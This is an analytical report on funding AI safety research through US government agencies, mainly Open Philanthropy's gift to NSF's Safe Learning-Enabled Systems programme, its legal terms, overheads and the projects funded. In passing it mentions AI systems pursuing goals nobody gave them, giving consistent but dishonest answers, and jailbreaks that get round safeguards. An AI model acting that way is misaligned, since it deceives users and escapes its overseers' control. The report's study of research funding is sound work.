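# Routing philanthropic AI safety money through government research agencies

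## What it means to fund AI safety research through a government agency

A philanthropy that wants to fund research into the safety of artificial intelligence can choose and pay researchers itself, through direct grants, or give the money to a government research agency that chooses and pays them. For example, in 2023 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, recommended a $5 million grant to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) programme. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a research fund with philanthropic, corporate and government partners. This report uses "donor" to mean the private philanthropy that supplies money to an agency's programme, and compares the agency route with direct grants.

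### AI safety research and its funders

The term "AI safety research" has a narrow sense and a broad one. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* uses it narrowly, to mean research that aims to reduce the risks of advanced AI, including existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future. This includes research on alignment, which the UK AI Security Institute defines as developing AI systems that operate according to human goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the more powerful systems that may follow them.

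NSF uses the broad sense of AI safety research. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the document that opened the programme, covers any system with machine-learning components, including those in medicine, criminal justice and finance. The unsafe behaviour it describes ranges from crashes and wrong predictions to a system competently achieving an objective nobody intended. Alignment researchers care mostly about that last kind of failure. A better safety monitor for a self-driving car therefore counts as AI safety research in the broad sense but hardly at all in the narrow one, so a donor who cares about the narrow sense has reason to ask which kind its money will fund.

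Philanthropy has paid for much of the narrow kind of AI safety research, and much of that money has come from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, by which time it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend grants. Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, supplies most of the money and sometimes declines a recommendation.

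Coefficient's case for spending on AI safety rests on a market failure. A company that advances AI capabilities collects the reward quickly, while the risks are uncertain, distant and mostly borne by other people, so competition pushes each company to spend too little on safety.

AI safety funding was small until recently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives two early estimates of about $40 million from the effective altruism movement in 2019 and between $10 million and $50 million spent on reducing AI risk in 2020. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected for 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the grant-making platform Manifund, ranks Coefficient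 as the biggest funder by far. The next largest in 2025 were Longview Philanthropy at $60 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million, though many of the digest's figures are best guesses.

Other funders are entering the field. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million in 2026. AI Forge, a joint US government programme of NSF and DARPA (the military's research agency), offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as AI interpretability and control.

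SLES looks smaller beside these totals than it did in 2023. When NSF announced the call that year, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* estimated that it roughly equaled a whole year of global AI safety funding. The comparison overstated SLES's relative size, since it set two years of NSF spending against an estimate for 2020, but it gives a fair idea of the scale at the time. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

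### Why a donor with its own grant-makers might use an agency

Philanthropies in this field are limited more by the staff available to judge research proposals than by money. Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on its work. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff explain that strategy work and headhunting take far more staff time per dollar than its other grantmaking, and that they closed an open request for proposals to free people for that work. An agency programme is in effect an open request for proposals staffed by the agency. Open Philanthropy helped fund one such call with a single $5 million recommendation. NSF expected to make about 18 awards under the call, and it found the reviewers, read the budgets and collected the reports.

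That explanation fits the facts, but the statements about staff time date from 2026, and Open Philanthropy's public notice of the SLES grant gives no reason for choosing NSF. Open Philanthropy may have been just as interested in bringing in outside judgment and other funders. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that philanthropic funding for AI safety is concentrated in Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and that other funders could correct their blind spots. Many grantees also want less than half of their income to come from any single source. An agency provides reviewers whom the donor did not hire and, if the programme goes well, a second source of money.

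### Three routes

A donor can contribute to an agency's own programme and let the agency decide every award. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures helped fund SLES, for example, but NSF alone made the award decisions.

In an agency-led fund, the agency runs the call for applications, and the partners may each judge them. One example is the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million. Its backers include the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI pledged $7.5 million, as described in its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

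A direct grant involves no agency. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it.

The same people can be involved in more than one funding route. In 2026 Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* lists among the founders Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and two members of the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. This one direct grant was several times the size of the whole fund that the AISI team had administered.

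### The path of an NSF grant

An NSF grant of this kind starts with a solicitation, the agency's formal call for proposals, which sets the topics, eligibility, award sizes and review criteria. NSF posted the SLES solicitation on 27 February 2023, with deadlines on 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four years. The rules described below are from 2023.

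Researchers write the proposals, but their institution is the formal applicant. The researcher who leads the project is called the principal investigator (PI). For SLES, NSF accepted proposals only from accredited US universities and colleges and from US non-profits such as independent laboratories and professional societies. The project description could be up to 15 pages long and needed separate sections on the system's components, the rationale for the safety claim, the safety plan and its validation. NSF returned any proposal that lacked one of these sections without reviewing it. A grant's budget can include indirect costs, which cover university overheads such as buildings and administration. The SLES solicitation set no special limit on these costs.

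The proposal then goes through merit review, NSF's form of peer review, in which NSF staff decide after getting advice from outside experts. A program officer, the NSF scientist in charge of the proposal, reads it and picks the reviewers, usually three to ten people from outside the agency. They may work separately, meet as a panel, or do both. Applicants can suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid, but the program officer doesn't have to follow these requests.

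Every NSF proposal, in any field, has to satisfy two criteria, intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). Under each, reviewers consider how original the idea is, whether the plan is sound and includes a way to measure success, how well qualified the team is, and whether it has the resources it needs. NSF can add criteria for a particular programme, and for SLES it also asked reviewers to assess the four special sections.

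The program officer then weighs the reviewers' advice and recommends to a division director that NSF fund or decline the proposal. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months of the deadline, but warns that large or complex proposals may take longer. If the director approves the proposal, a separate office reviews its business, financial and policy aspects, and only a grants officer in that office can commit NSF's funds. A PI who hires staff before that officer signs does so at their own risk.

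The award goes to the university, which receives the formal notice and the conditions attached to the money. The PI gets an explanation of the decision and the reviews, word for word but without the reviewers' names.

The PI must send the program officer a report each year, at least 90 days before the current budget period ends. The PI must also file a final report and a short public summary of the results within 120 days after the grant ends. If any of these is missing, NSF delays further payments on the grant and holds up other proposals from the same investigators. SLES also held annual meetings for its PIs, which their students could attend.

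Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could watch the review, read the proposals and the anonymised reviews, and see the annual and final reports. They had no vote, and their employees could not take part in any proposal, even through a letter of support.

### Possible gains and costs

Peer review is the most obvious thing an agency adds. Outside specialists may catch technical errors that a small philanthropic staff would miss. But they may also prefer work that resembles their own, and a panel of good computer scientists may include nobody who has thought much about catastrophic risk. It is therefore unclear whether their judgement improves the choice of safety projects or only the choice of sound computer science.

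NSF's calls go out to professors across the United States, many of whom might never apply to a philanthropy. Its first SLES awards went to teams at universities including Harvard, Princeton and Wisconsin-Madison. The benefit of this reach is hard to prove, because it depends on whether the money led people to take up safety problems or mostly funded retitled work that they would have done anyway.

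Government funding may also give AI safety research legitimacy. When NSF announced those awards, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the agency's commitment "sends a clear message to the AI research community" about the importance of safety. He was speaking for his own programme, so his words show what NSF hoped for. To tell whether the message had an effect, we would need to look at what researchers, universities and other agencies did afterwards.

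NSF planned to invest $20 million through SLES, and Open Philanthropy's recorded grant was $5 million, which suggests about three public dollars for each private one. This ratio overstates the donor's effect if NSF would have spent its share on similar research without the gift. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* describes the donor's support as essential to the call, but thanks in a post announcing and welcoming the programme are weak evidence of what NSF would otherwise have done.

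Despite these gains, funding through an agency is slower. The SLES call followed a year of negotiation, and NSF then aimed to make decisions within six months of the proposal deadline. According to Manifund, Coefficient promises decisions within three months for its current requests for capacity-building proposals. That is a fairer comparison for an open call than the 12-day approval for Tsimerman's institute, which Coefficient picked to show off its speed.

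NSF's review criteria may also be a poor fit for the donor's goals. Coefficient compares causes by how important and neglected they are and how much progress money can buy, then looks for the largest expected effect per dollar. NSF's reviewers consider whether a proposal would advance knowledge and benefit society, and in 2023 the benefits that counted included better science education and US economic competitiveness. A proposal could score well on both criteria and do very little about the dangers the donor wants to reduce. The four extra SLES criteria narrow that gap, but none requires reviewers to assess how much a project would reduce catastrophic risk.

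A donor without a vote on awards can shape the research only through the text of the solicitation. How much control over topics does the donor lose once NSF publishes that text and professors start interpreting it?

An agency also answers to a government, whose priorities can change. NSF made all SLES spending subject to the availability of funds. NSF's 2023 list of broader impacts included the full participation of women and other under-represented groups in science, a goal that another administration might drop or oppose. A philanthropy that makes direct grants may also change its priorities, but it controls when that happens.

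## How a private donation becomes a federal grant

### What the law allows

A US government agency may keep a private gift for its own use only if a statute specifically lets it accept one. Congress sets how much each agency may spend, and an agency could otherwise get around that limit by adding private money to its budget. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explained the rule in *Gifts of Goods and Services to the Government* (2002). GAO was answering a question about goods and services, but the same reasoning applies to money.

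NSF has such a statute, in the section of the U.S. Code headed *General authority of Foundation*. It lets NSF receive and use donated funds as long as the donor's only restriction is that the money further one or more of NSF's general purposes. Those purposes are very broad, covering the progress of science, national health, prosperity and welfare, and national defence. On a plain reading, NSF can't accept money on the condition that it goes to AI safety, let alone to a particular professor. Congress added one exception in 2007, for prize competitions in basic research. A donor could therefore tie a gift to a prize for solving a problem in the theory of machine learning, but not to a programme of three-year grants.

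NSF follows the same reading in practice, telling prospective donors that it treats their money as an "unconditional gift." It can refuse a donation, and generally does when the donor is doing business with the agency or wants to. That rule probably posed little difficulty for Open Philanthropy, which gives research grants and doesn't compete for them.

Foreign governments have more control than private donors over where their money goes. NSF's *Financial Statements* (2023) describe contributions from foreign governments that NSF may pass only to the project each government chose to support. NSF never owns these funds and keeps them in a separate Treasury account, which held $71 million in September 2023. Private donations become NSF's own money, available for its programmes in general.

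Those donations are a small part of NSF's budget. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Appropriations, Outlays, and Balances*, NSF's donations account began the 2025 fiscal year with $79.2 million, gained $26.3 million in new spending authority, paid out $16.0 million and ended with $89.4 million. NSF's new spending authority from all sources was about $9.1 billion, so donations supplied roughly 0.3% of it. A $5 million gift would equal about a fifth of the donations account's new spending authority that year. Donated money does not expire, whereas NSF must commit most of its annual research appropriation within two years.

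### How an unrestricted gift can still have a purpose

Open Philanthropy's notice seems to conflict with this law, which doesn't allow donors to restrict their gifts. The notice describes a grant to support one programme, SLES, with NSF to "regrant the funds" to research on guaranteeing the safety of machine learning systems.

The two sides probably agree on the programme before any money moves. NSF then publicly commits to running it, and the donor makes an unrestricted gift, expecting NSF to do so. NSF presented this kind of arrangement to companies in its *TIP overview for Industry Partnership Summit* (2023). (TIP is the NSF directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships.) In one AI partnership, several companies agreed to make unrestricted donations every year and had input into the request for proposals. After NSF made its awards, the companies could offer the researchers software,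 data sets and visiting staff. A company in such a partnership can influence the request for proposals while NSF is drafting it, and can stop giving if it dislikes the results.

After the SLES deal, NSF published a standard four-stage process for setting up partnerships. First, NSF and the partner look for shared priorities. They then sign a memorandum of intent, which NSF expects to take less than a month. Next, they design the programme together and write a partnership management plan, which covers each side's role, the money and other resources, the timetable, and how closely the partner wants to be involved with proposals and awardees. Finally, they announce the programme, and NSF manages the proposals, reviews and awards. A partner can help create a new programme, add a topic to an existing one, or supplement grants that NSF has already made.

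NSF's template for the memorandum, *Memorandum of Intent* (2026), gives the donor very little legal protection. It creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spend anything. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If their representatives can't settle a dispute, each side writes down its position and the dispute goes to an assistant director at NSF and an official of similar rank at the partner. Partner staff who see confidential proposals must follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as NSF's staff and reviewers.

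If NSF had signed a memorandum like this for SLES, received the $5 million and then cancelled the second round of awards, Open Philanthropy could have complained, left the partnership and refused to give again. It probably couldn't have forced NSF to return the money or spend it on AI safety. A philanthropy that makes a direct grant can write a purpose into the grant agreement, pay in instalments and ask for unspent money back. When it gives through an agency, it relies mostly on trust and on the agency's wish to attract other donors.

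NSF has good reasons to keep its word. Cancelling a programme it had announced with a named donor would embarrass the agency and discourage future partners. These reasons are strongest while the officials who made the deal are still in charge and want partnerships.

### The terms of the SLES gift

If a memorandum takes less than a month, most of the year of negotiation before the SLES call presumably went to finding interested officials, agreeing on the subject and drafting the call. NSF described the objective as building on the "joint goals" of the agency, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and put both donors' logos beside its own on the solicitation.

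NSF split the planned $20 million equally between two rounds, each with up to five of the smaller awards and up to four of the larger ones. At their maximum sizes, all nine awards in a round add up to exactly $10 million. Open Philanthropy's $5 million was a quarter of the total budget, or half of one round. That alone would have paid for three projects at the $1.5 million maximum, with $500,000 left over.

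The donors couldn't identify three particular projects as theirs, though. NSF required every funded team to acknowledge both the agency and its partners in reports and publications. Its sample wording describes the work as supported "in part by funds provided to the National Science Foundation" by the donors. This suggests that the private money went to NSF rather than separately to the universities, which matches Open Philanthropy's notice. Under this requirement, a paper from any SLES project could carry the donors' names, even if they would never have picked that project.

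The programme barred the donors' employees from joining proposals, which protected it from the suspicion that the donors were paying their own staff through a public agency. The ban didn't cover researchers who already had grants from Open Philanthropy. Including them would have removed the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it would also have excluded many of the people with the most experience in alignment, because so much of the field's money came from Open Philanthropy.

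A philanthropy that also makes direct grants can use the project reports NSF agreed to share. They show which teams are making progress and might deserve more money. It could get similar reports from its own grantees, but it would first have to find and fund them.

Open Philanthropy also recommended $309,441 to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for research on machine learning in safety-critical settings. The National Academies are an established scientific institution that advises the government, but they are private, so a donor can pay them for work on a chosen subject without meeting the conditions in NSF's gift law.

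### Amazon's fairness programme

NSF had already co-funded an AI programme of about the same size as SLES. In 2019 it launched Fairness in Artificial Intelligence with Amazon, to study subjects such as bias, transparency and accountability in AI systems. According to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), each partner intended to provide about $10 million over three years. Amazon was therefore paying half, whereas Open Philanthropy's grant covered a quarter of SLES.

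The two partners also seem to have paid in different ways. In its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, NSF warns that the award budgets on its website include only its own share, and that Amazon provided additional funding for the same projects. Amazon probably paid the researchers' institutions separately. Money that never enters NSF's accounts isn't a donation to NSF, so the ban on restricted gifts wouldn't apply to it. A partner that pays this way can restrict its money to particular projects and set its own payment terms, but it has to handle contracts and payments that NSF would otherwise manage.

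Amazon had no vote on awards. The final call (NSF, 2021) let people who worked for Amazon join a proposal if their main job was elsewhere and they took part only in that role. A professor who spent one day a week at Amazon could therefore apply. SLES made no such exception for its donors' employees, but the Amazon rules also covered consultants, whom the SLES ban didn't mention.

Amazon's involvement drew criticism from the start. Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, wrote in *Nature* that companies' input was essential but that they "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" on the effects of their systems (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, 2019). He feared that industry money would corrupt the process, and wanted public funding, peer review and openness to civil society. The Intercept (2019) listed the programme alongside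 other corporate projects on AI ethics, such as Facebook's $7.5 million for a research centre in Munich.

NSF's reply appears in full in AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019). The agency repeated that Amazon would play no part in selecting proposals and said it expected the research to produce open-source tools, public data sets and widely accessible papers. Amazon's researchers could advise a project or host its student interns only if the awardee asked or agreed. NSF also told awardees not to give Amazon any information they didn't intend to share widely.

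These safeguards address the worry that Amazon would reward friendly researchers or get early access to results, but not Benkler's main complaint, which is about who chooses the research questions. The 2021 call's goal was AI systems that people would find trustworthy and that would be "readily accepted and deployed". A company that sells AI has an interest in that goal. The call would have been a poor fit for someone who thought certain systems shouldn't be deployed at all, however fairly NSF reviewed the proposals. The wording doesn't prove that Amazon influenced the goal, since NSF also wants American technology to succeed and may well have chosen it for its own reasons.

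The same objection applies less strongly to Open Philanthropy, which doesn't sell AI systems and so had no product to protect. But it had strong opinions about which dangers mattered, and an agreement on joint goals gave it a chance to write those opinions into a federal call. Whether that is a problem depends partly on whether the opinions are right. People who think AI risks are overblown will see a wealthy donor steering public money, but the same influence will seem a useful correction to anyone who thinks universities neglect severe risks.

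Joint calls with companies were common by then. *Industry Government Joint Solicitations* (2022), a presentation from UIDP, an association that promotes university-industry partnerships, lists 11 companies that funded such calls between 2018 and 2022, including Google, Intel and Microsoft. Some calls required open-source licences, while others gave both the government and the company a licence to use the results. NSF's SLES call offered its donors no such licence.

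### A similar deal with the Walton Family Foundation

NSF has since used terms much like those of SLES with another philanthropy. Granted's *NSF Put a Private Foundation Inside One of Its Own Solicitations* (2026) describes a $9 million programme, partly funded by the Walton Family Foundation, to build data sets on school mathematics. The foundation's staff and partners can't take part in proposals. As in SLES, applicants can't offer their own money to strengthen a bid. Publications must credit both funders, and the foundation receives project reports after NSF has reviewed them.

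The Walton deal looks more like a repeat of an existing model than a new one, although Granted, which sells grant-writing software, presents it as unusual and probably a pilot. The SLES solicitation contained nearly the same rules almost three years earlier. One difference is that NSF reviews the Walton reports before sharing them, a step the SLES solicitation didn't mention.

Philanthropies and NSF have shown interest in more such deals. In September 2025, senior leaders from 27 philanthropic organisations met NSF officials to discuss joint investments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report*. Evidence on how well partnerships work is harder to find. NSF hired the research organisations Westat and RAND to evaluate its partnerships with private industry, according to Westat's letter to participants, *Email for Treatment Projects*. That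 evaluation might help a philanthropy judge how well NSF works with outside funders. But companies often want future employees or usable technology from a partnership, so a philanthropy that wants to reduce risk would have to judge success differently.

### How much of the money reaches the research

A university usually charges indirect costs as a percentage of a project's direct costs, which include salaries, travel and computing. Because NSF set no special limit for SLES, universities could charge their normal federal rates. Private foundations often pay much lower rates.

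If the indirect cost rate applies to all direct costs, the amount left for research is the total award divided by one plus the rate. For illustration, a $1 million award leaves about $645,000 ($1,000,000 ÷ 1.55) at a high federal rate of 55%, and about $909,000 at a low foundation cap of 10%.

| Indirect cost rate | Left for research | Paid for overheads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $909,000 | $91,000 |
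| 25% | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| 40% | $714,000 | $286,000 |
| 55% | $645,000 | $355,000 |

A 55% overhead rate adds 55 cents to each dollar of research spending, so overheads make up about 35% of the total award, not 55%.

In practice, universities normally exempt large equipment, students' tuition and most of the money passed on to partner institutions from overheads. If $150,000 of a project's costs were exempt, a $1 million award with a 55% overhead rate would leave about $698,000 for the project instead of $645,000. The gap between the two routes is therefore smaller for projects that spend heavily on equipment or tuition.

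Overheads pay for laboratories, electricity, libraries and the staff who manage grants. When a foundation pays only 10% for overheads, the university has to cover the rest from other income or move some of these items into the project's direct budget. This is one reason universities and the federal government have since fought over caps on overhead rates.

For the donor, though, the difference is large. Using the same illustrative rates and ignoring exemptions, $5 million would put about $4.55 million into research through direct grants at 10%, but only about $3.23 million through NSF at 55%. The donor would lose about $1.3 million of research by using the agency, before counting any public money the gift attracted.

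To make up the loss, NSF would have to spend about $7.05 million in total, since $7.05 million ÷ 1.55 is $4.55 million. About $2.05 million of that would have to be public money that NSF would otherwise have spent on something else, or 41 cents for each donated dollar. The SLES budget had three public dollars for each private one, which would be more than enough unless NSF would have spent nearly all of that public money on similar research anyway. The true break-even point is somewhat lower, because NSF found, judged and monitored the SLES projects, and the calculation leaves out what a philanthropy making direct grants would have to pay its own staff to do that work.

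## Control over topics: what the call asked for and what it funded

The comparison of overheads treats every dollar of research as equally useful to the donor, which is fair only if NSF funded work the donor wanted. Open Philanthropy had no vote on the SLES awards, so its best chance to influence them was through the wording of the solicitation.

### The kind of safety NSF asked for

NSF began with a weakness in the usual way of testing machine learning. Engineers measure how often a model is right on a fixed set of examples, and therefore learn little about how it will behave in conditions the examples leave out. NSF accepted that checking every possible input might be impossible, so it suggested that researchers generate test conditions systematically, based on a realistic but suitably pessimistic picture of where the system will operate.

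Each proposal had to make an "end-to-end" safety claim, about the behaviour of the whole system. For a self-driving car, the claim might be that it won't hit a pedestrian at speeds up to 30 miles an hour in dry weather. That depends on the vision model, the brakes, the planning software and what the car does when the vision model is unsure. A finding that the vision model recognises 99.9% of pedestrians describes only one component. Researchers had to state their claim precisely and support it with analysis, backed by experiments, a mathematical proof or both.

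NSF also asked for two kinds of work closer to alignment research. One was better monitoring to catch unforeseen hazards and odd behaviour, including after a system is in use. The other was interpretability, meaning ways to reverse-engineer and inspect a model's internal logic to find unexpected behaviour that external testing would miss. Interpretability was probably the part of the solicitation nearest to Open Philanthropy's own interests. But NSF said only that safety may require such methods "in some instances", whereas it required every applicant to make an end-to-end claim.

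The four compulsory sections turned these ideas into a form that applicants had to fill in:

- **Components:** the parts of the system that learn, and why they suit it.
- **Rationale:** the safety claim in plain language, and why it matters for this system.
- **Safety Plan:** the assumptions about the environment under which the claim holds, and an automated or partly automated way to measure how far the system meets it.
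- **Validation:** a plan to test all this through simulation, prototypes and a real system, which could be a small-scale one.

A control engineer can fill in this form easily. For a drone with a learned controller, the claim might be that it never hits the ceiling, the assumption might be a maximum wind speed, and the validation might be a series of flights. The form is harder for a researcher who studies chatbots, because the environment is whatever users type and a claim such as "the model does not mislead people" has no agreed mathematical definition. Language models were still eligible because NSF included general-purpose learning systems that others later adapt to many uses.

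The rules for the larger "Synergy" awards gave a further advantage to laboratories that already had robots or test vehicles. Applicants had to plan experiments on an actual learning-enabled system, or NSF would return the proposal without review. Language models counted as such systems, so the rule didn't exclude researchers who worked on them. Teams applying for the smaller "Foundation" awards could rely more on theory and simulation.

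### What NSF excluded

NSF excluded projects that applied existing machine learning methods without considering issues such as robustness or rare extreme events. It also excluded work on learning systems that didn't also focus on their safety, and projects that made systems safer mainly by improving standard performance. For example, preventing crashes through better accuracy wasn't enough to qualify a pedestrian detector for funding.

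Alignment researchers disagreed about how much the rule on standard performance excluded. The forum post that welcomed the call in 2023 said NSF had ruled out safety research with high "capabilities externalities", meaning that it also makes AI more powerful. A commenter replied that the wording excluded only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on standard measures. On this reading, NSF could still fund a project that improved a model's situational awareness (its grasp of what it is and what is happening around it), or one whose insights into models were more useful for building stronger systems than for making them safe.

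The commenter's reading fits the text better. NSF's rule is about how a project makes systems safer and doesn't mention what else people might do with the results. NSF also invited methods for improving a system's performance by directly changing its internal logic, which a company could use to build a stronger product. A donor wanting to exclude research that speeds up AI development would have needed another sentence in the call, perhaps one asking applicants to assess that risk. NSF might have refused to add it, since advancing science is part of its mission and reviewers would have struggled to apply it.

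NSF's last exclusion, research on securing systems against adversaries, was probably a bigger loss for the donor. On a plain reading, it rules out much of the work on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and on attackers who tamper with training data. NSF may have wanted to leave such work to its cybersecurity programmes. But security and safety are hard to separate in language models, because researchers often look for a model's dangerous behaviour by attacking it.

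### The first round of awards

In its first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more than the $10 million and nine projects it had planned. The table classifies the projects by the system they study and their main method. Several use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

| Institutions | System studied | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin-Madison | Machine learning models in general | Detecting data unlike the training data |
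| Princeton | Self-driving cars and home robots | A supervisor that watches the robot and intervenes |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Power systems | Cooperative decision-making and stress tests |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Reinforcement learning systems | Learning the spread of possible outcomes, not just the average |
| Pennsylvania | Robots that rely on vision | Reinforcement learning with formal safety requirements |
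| Harvard | Generative AI such as ChatGPT | Mathematical theory, checks and fail-safes |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous vehicles and aircraft | Safe adaptation to unexpected changes and obstacles |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Systems in unknown environments | Robust design combined with live monitoring |
| Virginia | Self-driving cars | Generating rare but realistic crash scenarios |
| Nebraska-Lincoln, Augusta | Autonomous systems | Formal verification |
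| UCLA, Illinois | AI that generates sequences, such as text | Verifying and enforcing safety constraints |

Of the 11 projects, the two led from Harvard and UCLA centre on generative AI, and eight concern control, robotics, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning. The Wisconsin project fits neither group because its method for recognising unfamiliar data could apply equally to medical classifiers, chatbots and cars.

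Longer descriptions of individual projects support this classification. According to its abstract, Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* would include tests on F1Tenth, a set of small but real self-driving cars with a matching simulator. The team planned a formal language for safety requirements that involve both probability and the order of events, and software to check whether a neural network meets them. The result can be a yes or no, or a number showing how safe the system is.

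Hovakimyan, who leads the Illinois and South Carolina project, works on a "Simplex" design for self-driving cars and aeroplanes, according to Illinois MechSE, the university's mechanical engineering department. A high-performance controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simpler, trusted controller takes over when safety is in doubt. *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, from Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, GRASP Lab, describes a related idea. The lab's researchers first design a system that can provably handle known uncertainties, then add automated monitoring for when it is running.

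The two generative AI projects made up 18% of the projects funded, but their share of the money may have been higher or lower. NSF's announcement doesn't give the amount for each project. If both received the maximum award of $1.5 million, they took $3 million, or 28% of the round's funding. If both were Foundation projects and received that category's maximum of $800,000, they took 15%.

At least one robotics project, Pennsylvania's work on vision-based robots, was in the larger Synergy category, according to GRASP Lab. The grant-listing site FindGrants shows "up to $400K" for an award with the same abstract as the Nebraska and Augusta project. NSF can split a joint project into separate awards, so that amount may cover only one university's part.

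### The second round

In February 2025 the University of Pennsylvania hosted a meeting of SLES investigators and other AI safety researchers. The agenda in the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks by SLES investigators. Twelve of the speakers match first-round projects. The other nine probably won awards in the second round, as did Xi Peng of the University of Delaware, who presented a poster on autonomous vehicles.

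Judging mostly by their titles, five of these ten projects are about vehicles, robots or groups of autonomous machines, including work at the University of New Hampshire on robots that help older people live at home. One is about language models. Two, at Utah and Oregon State, study how to give a machine the right goals, either by learning what people want under uncertainty or by matching the machine's norms to theirs. Of the remaining two, one is about the long-term effects of people and AI on each other, and the other is about neural networks that process linked data such as social networks.

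The Utah and Oregon State projects show that "generative AI" and "alignment" are different categories. A robot that learns the wrong goal from human feedback has an alignment problem even if it generates no text. A donor might reasonably value those two projects more than one that checks a chatbot for factual mistakes.

The language model project looks partly like that kind of checking. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an $800,000 award to two Illinois professors, Han Zhao and Tong Zhang. They want models to respond properly to unfamiliar situations, give consistent answers to similar questions, and serve users' aims without false or misleading information. They plan to calculate safety scores from the model's output instead of relying on people to label bad answers. To do this they will use optimal transport, a way of measuring how different two distributions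 are. They will retrain open models, whose weights they can change, to make unsafe answers less likely, and will use repeated prompting for closed models.

These are useful aims, but hallucination and inconsistency differ from the failure Open Philanthropy worries about most, which is a capable system deliberately pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Better measures of consistency might help detect such a system, or might miss one that gave consistent but dishonest answers.

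The vehicle projects are further away. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study cyber-physical systems (physical machinery controlled by computers), lists a Purdue award titled *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*. It runs from October 2024 to September 2027 and covers software failures in near-collisions. At Cornell and Georgia Tech, Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, combine controllers built on a mathematical model of the machine with controllers that learn without one. They plan experiments with robotic cars in a scaled-down city and a virtual reality driving simulator.

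The abstract for the Cornell and Georgia Tech project, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats whole phrases from the solicitation, including its criticism of fixed test sets and its call for monitoring of "anomalous and unsafe behavior". The donor's language therefore reached a control theory grant almost unchanged. The researchers weren't necessarily insincere, since monitoring a robotic car is a fair response to what NSF wrote, but a donor can't tell from such phrases whether applicants share its concerns.

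Across both rounds, three of these 21 projects centre on generative AI or language models. If NSF spent the planned $10 million in the second round, the two rounds totalled about $20.9 million, and the three projects received at most $3.8 million, or 18%. If the two projects whose amounts are unclear each received the first round's average, the three would have received about $2.8 million, or 13%. Any second-round project missing from the meeting's programme would change these figures somewhat.

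### Why the awards leaned towards control

The investigators' backgrounds match the projects. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), the report of the Pennsylvania meeting, says most of them came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods (the use of mathematics to prove that software behaves as specified). The meeting's organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing to widen the discussion.

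Alur and colleagues also describe the programme's purpose more narrowly than the solicitation did. They say NSF selected investigators to improve the safety of autonomous systems that learn, whereas the call was open to almost any system that learns. Within two years, the programme's own community had come to see it as mostly about autonomous machines.

The compulsory sections may have caused some of this, since they favoured people who already wrote down operating conditions and proved things about them. The pool of applicants may have mattered just as much. In early 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, universities had many control engineers with test vehicles but far fewer professors studying the safety of large language models. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many language model researchers applied and how their proposals scored. If few applied, the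 donor could have improved the result by recruiting applicants, without changing the solicitation.

### What the researchers have produced

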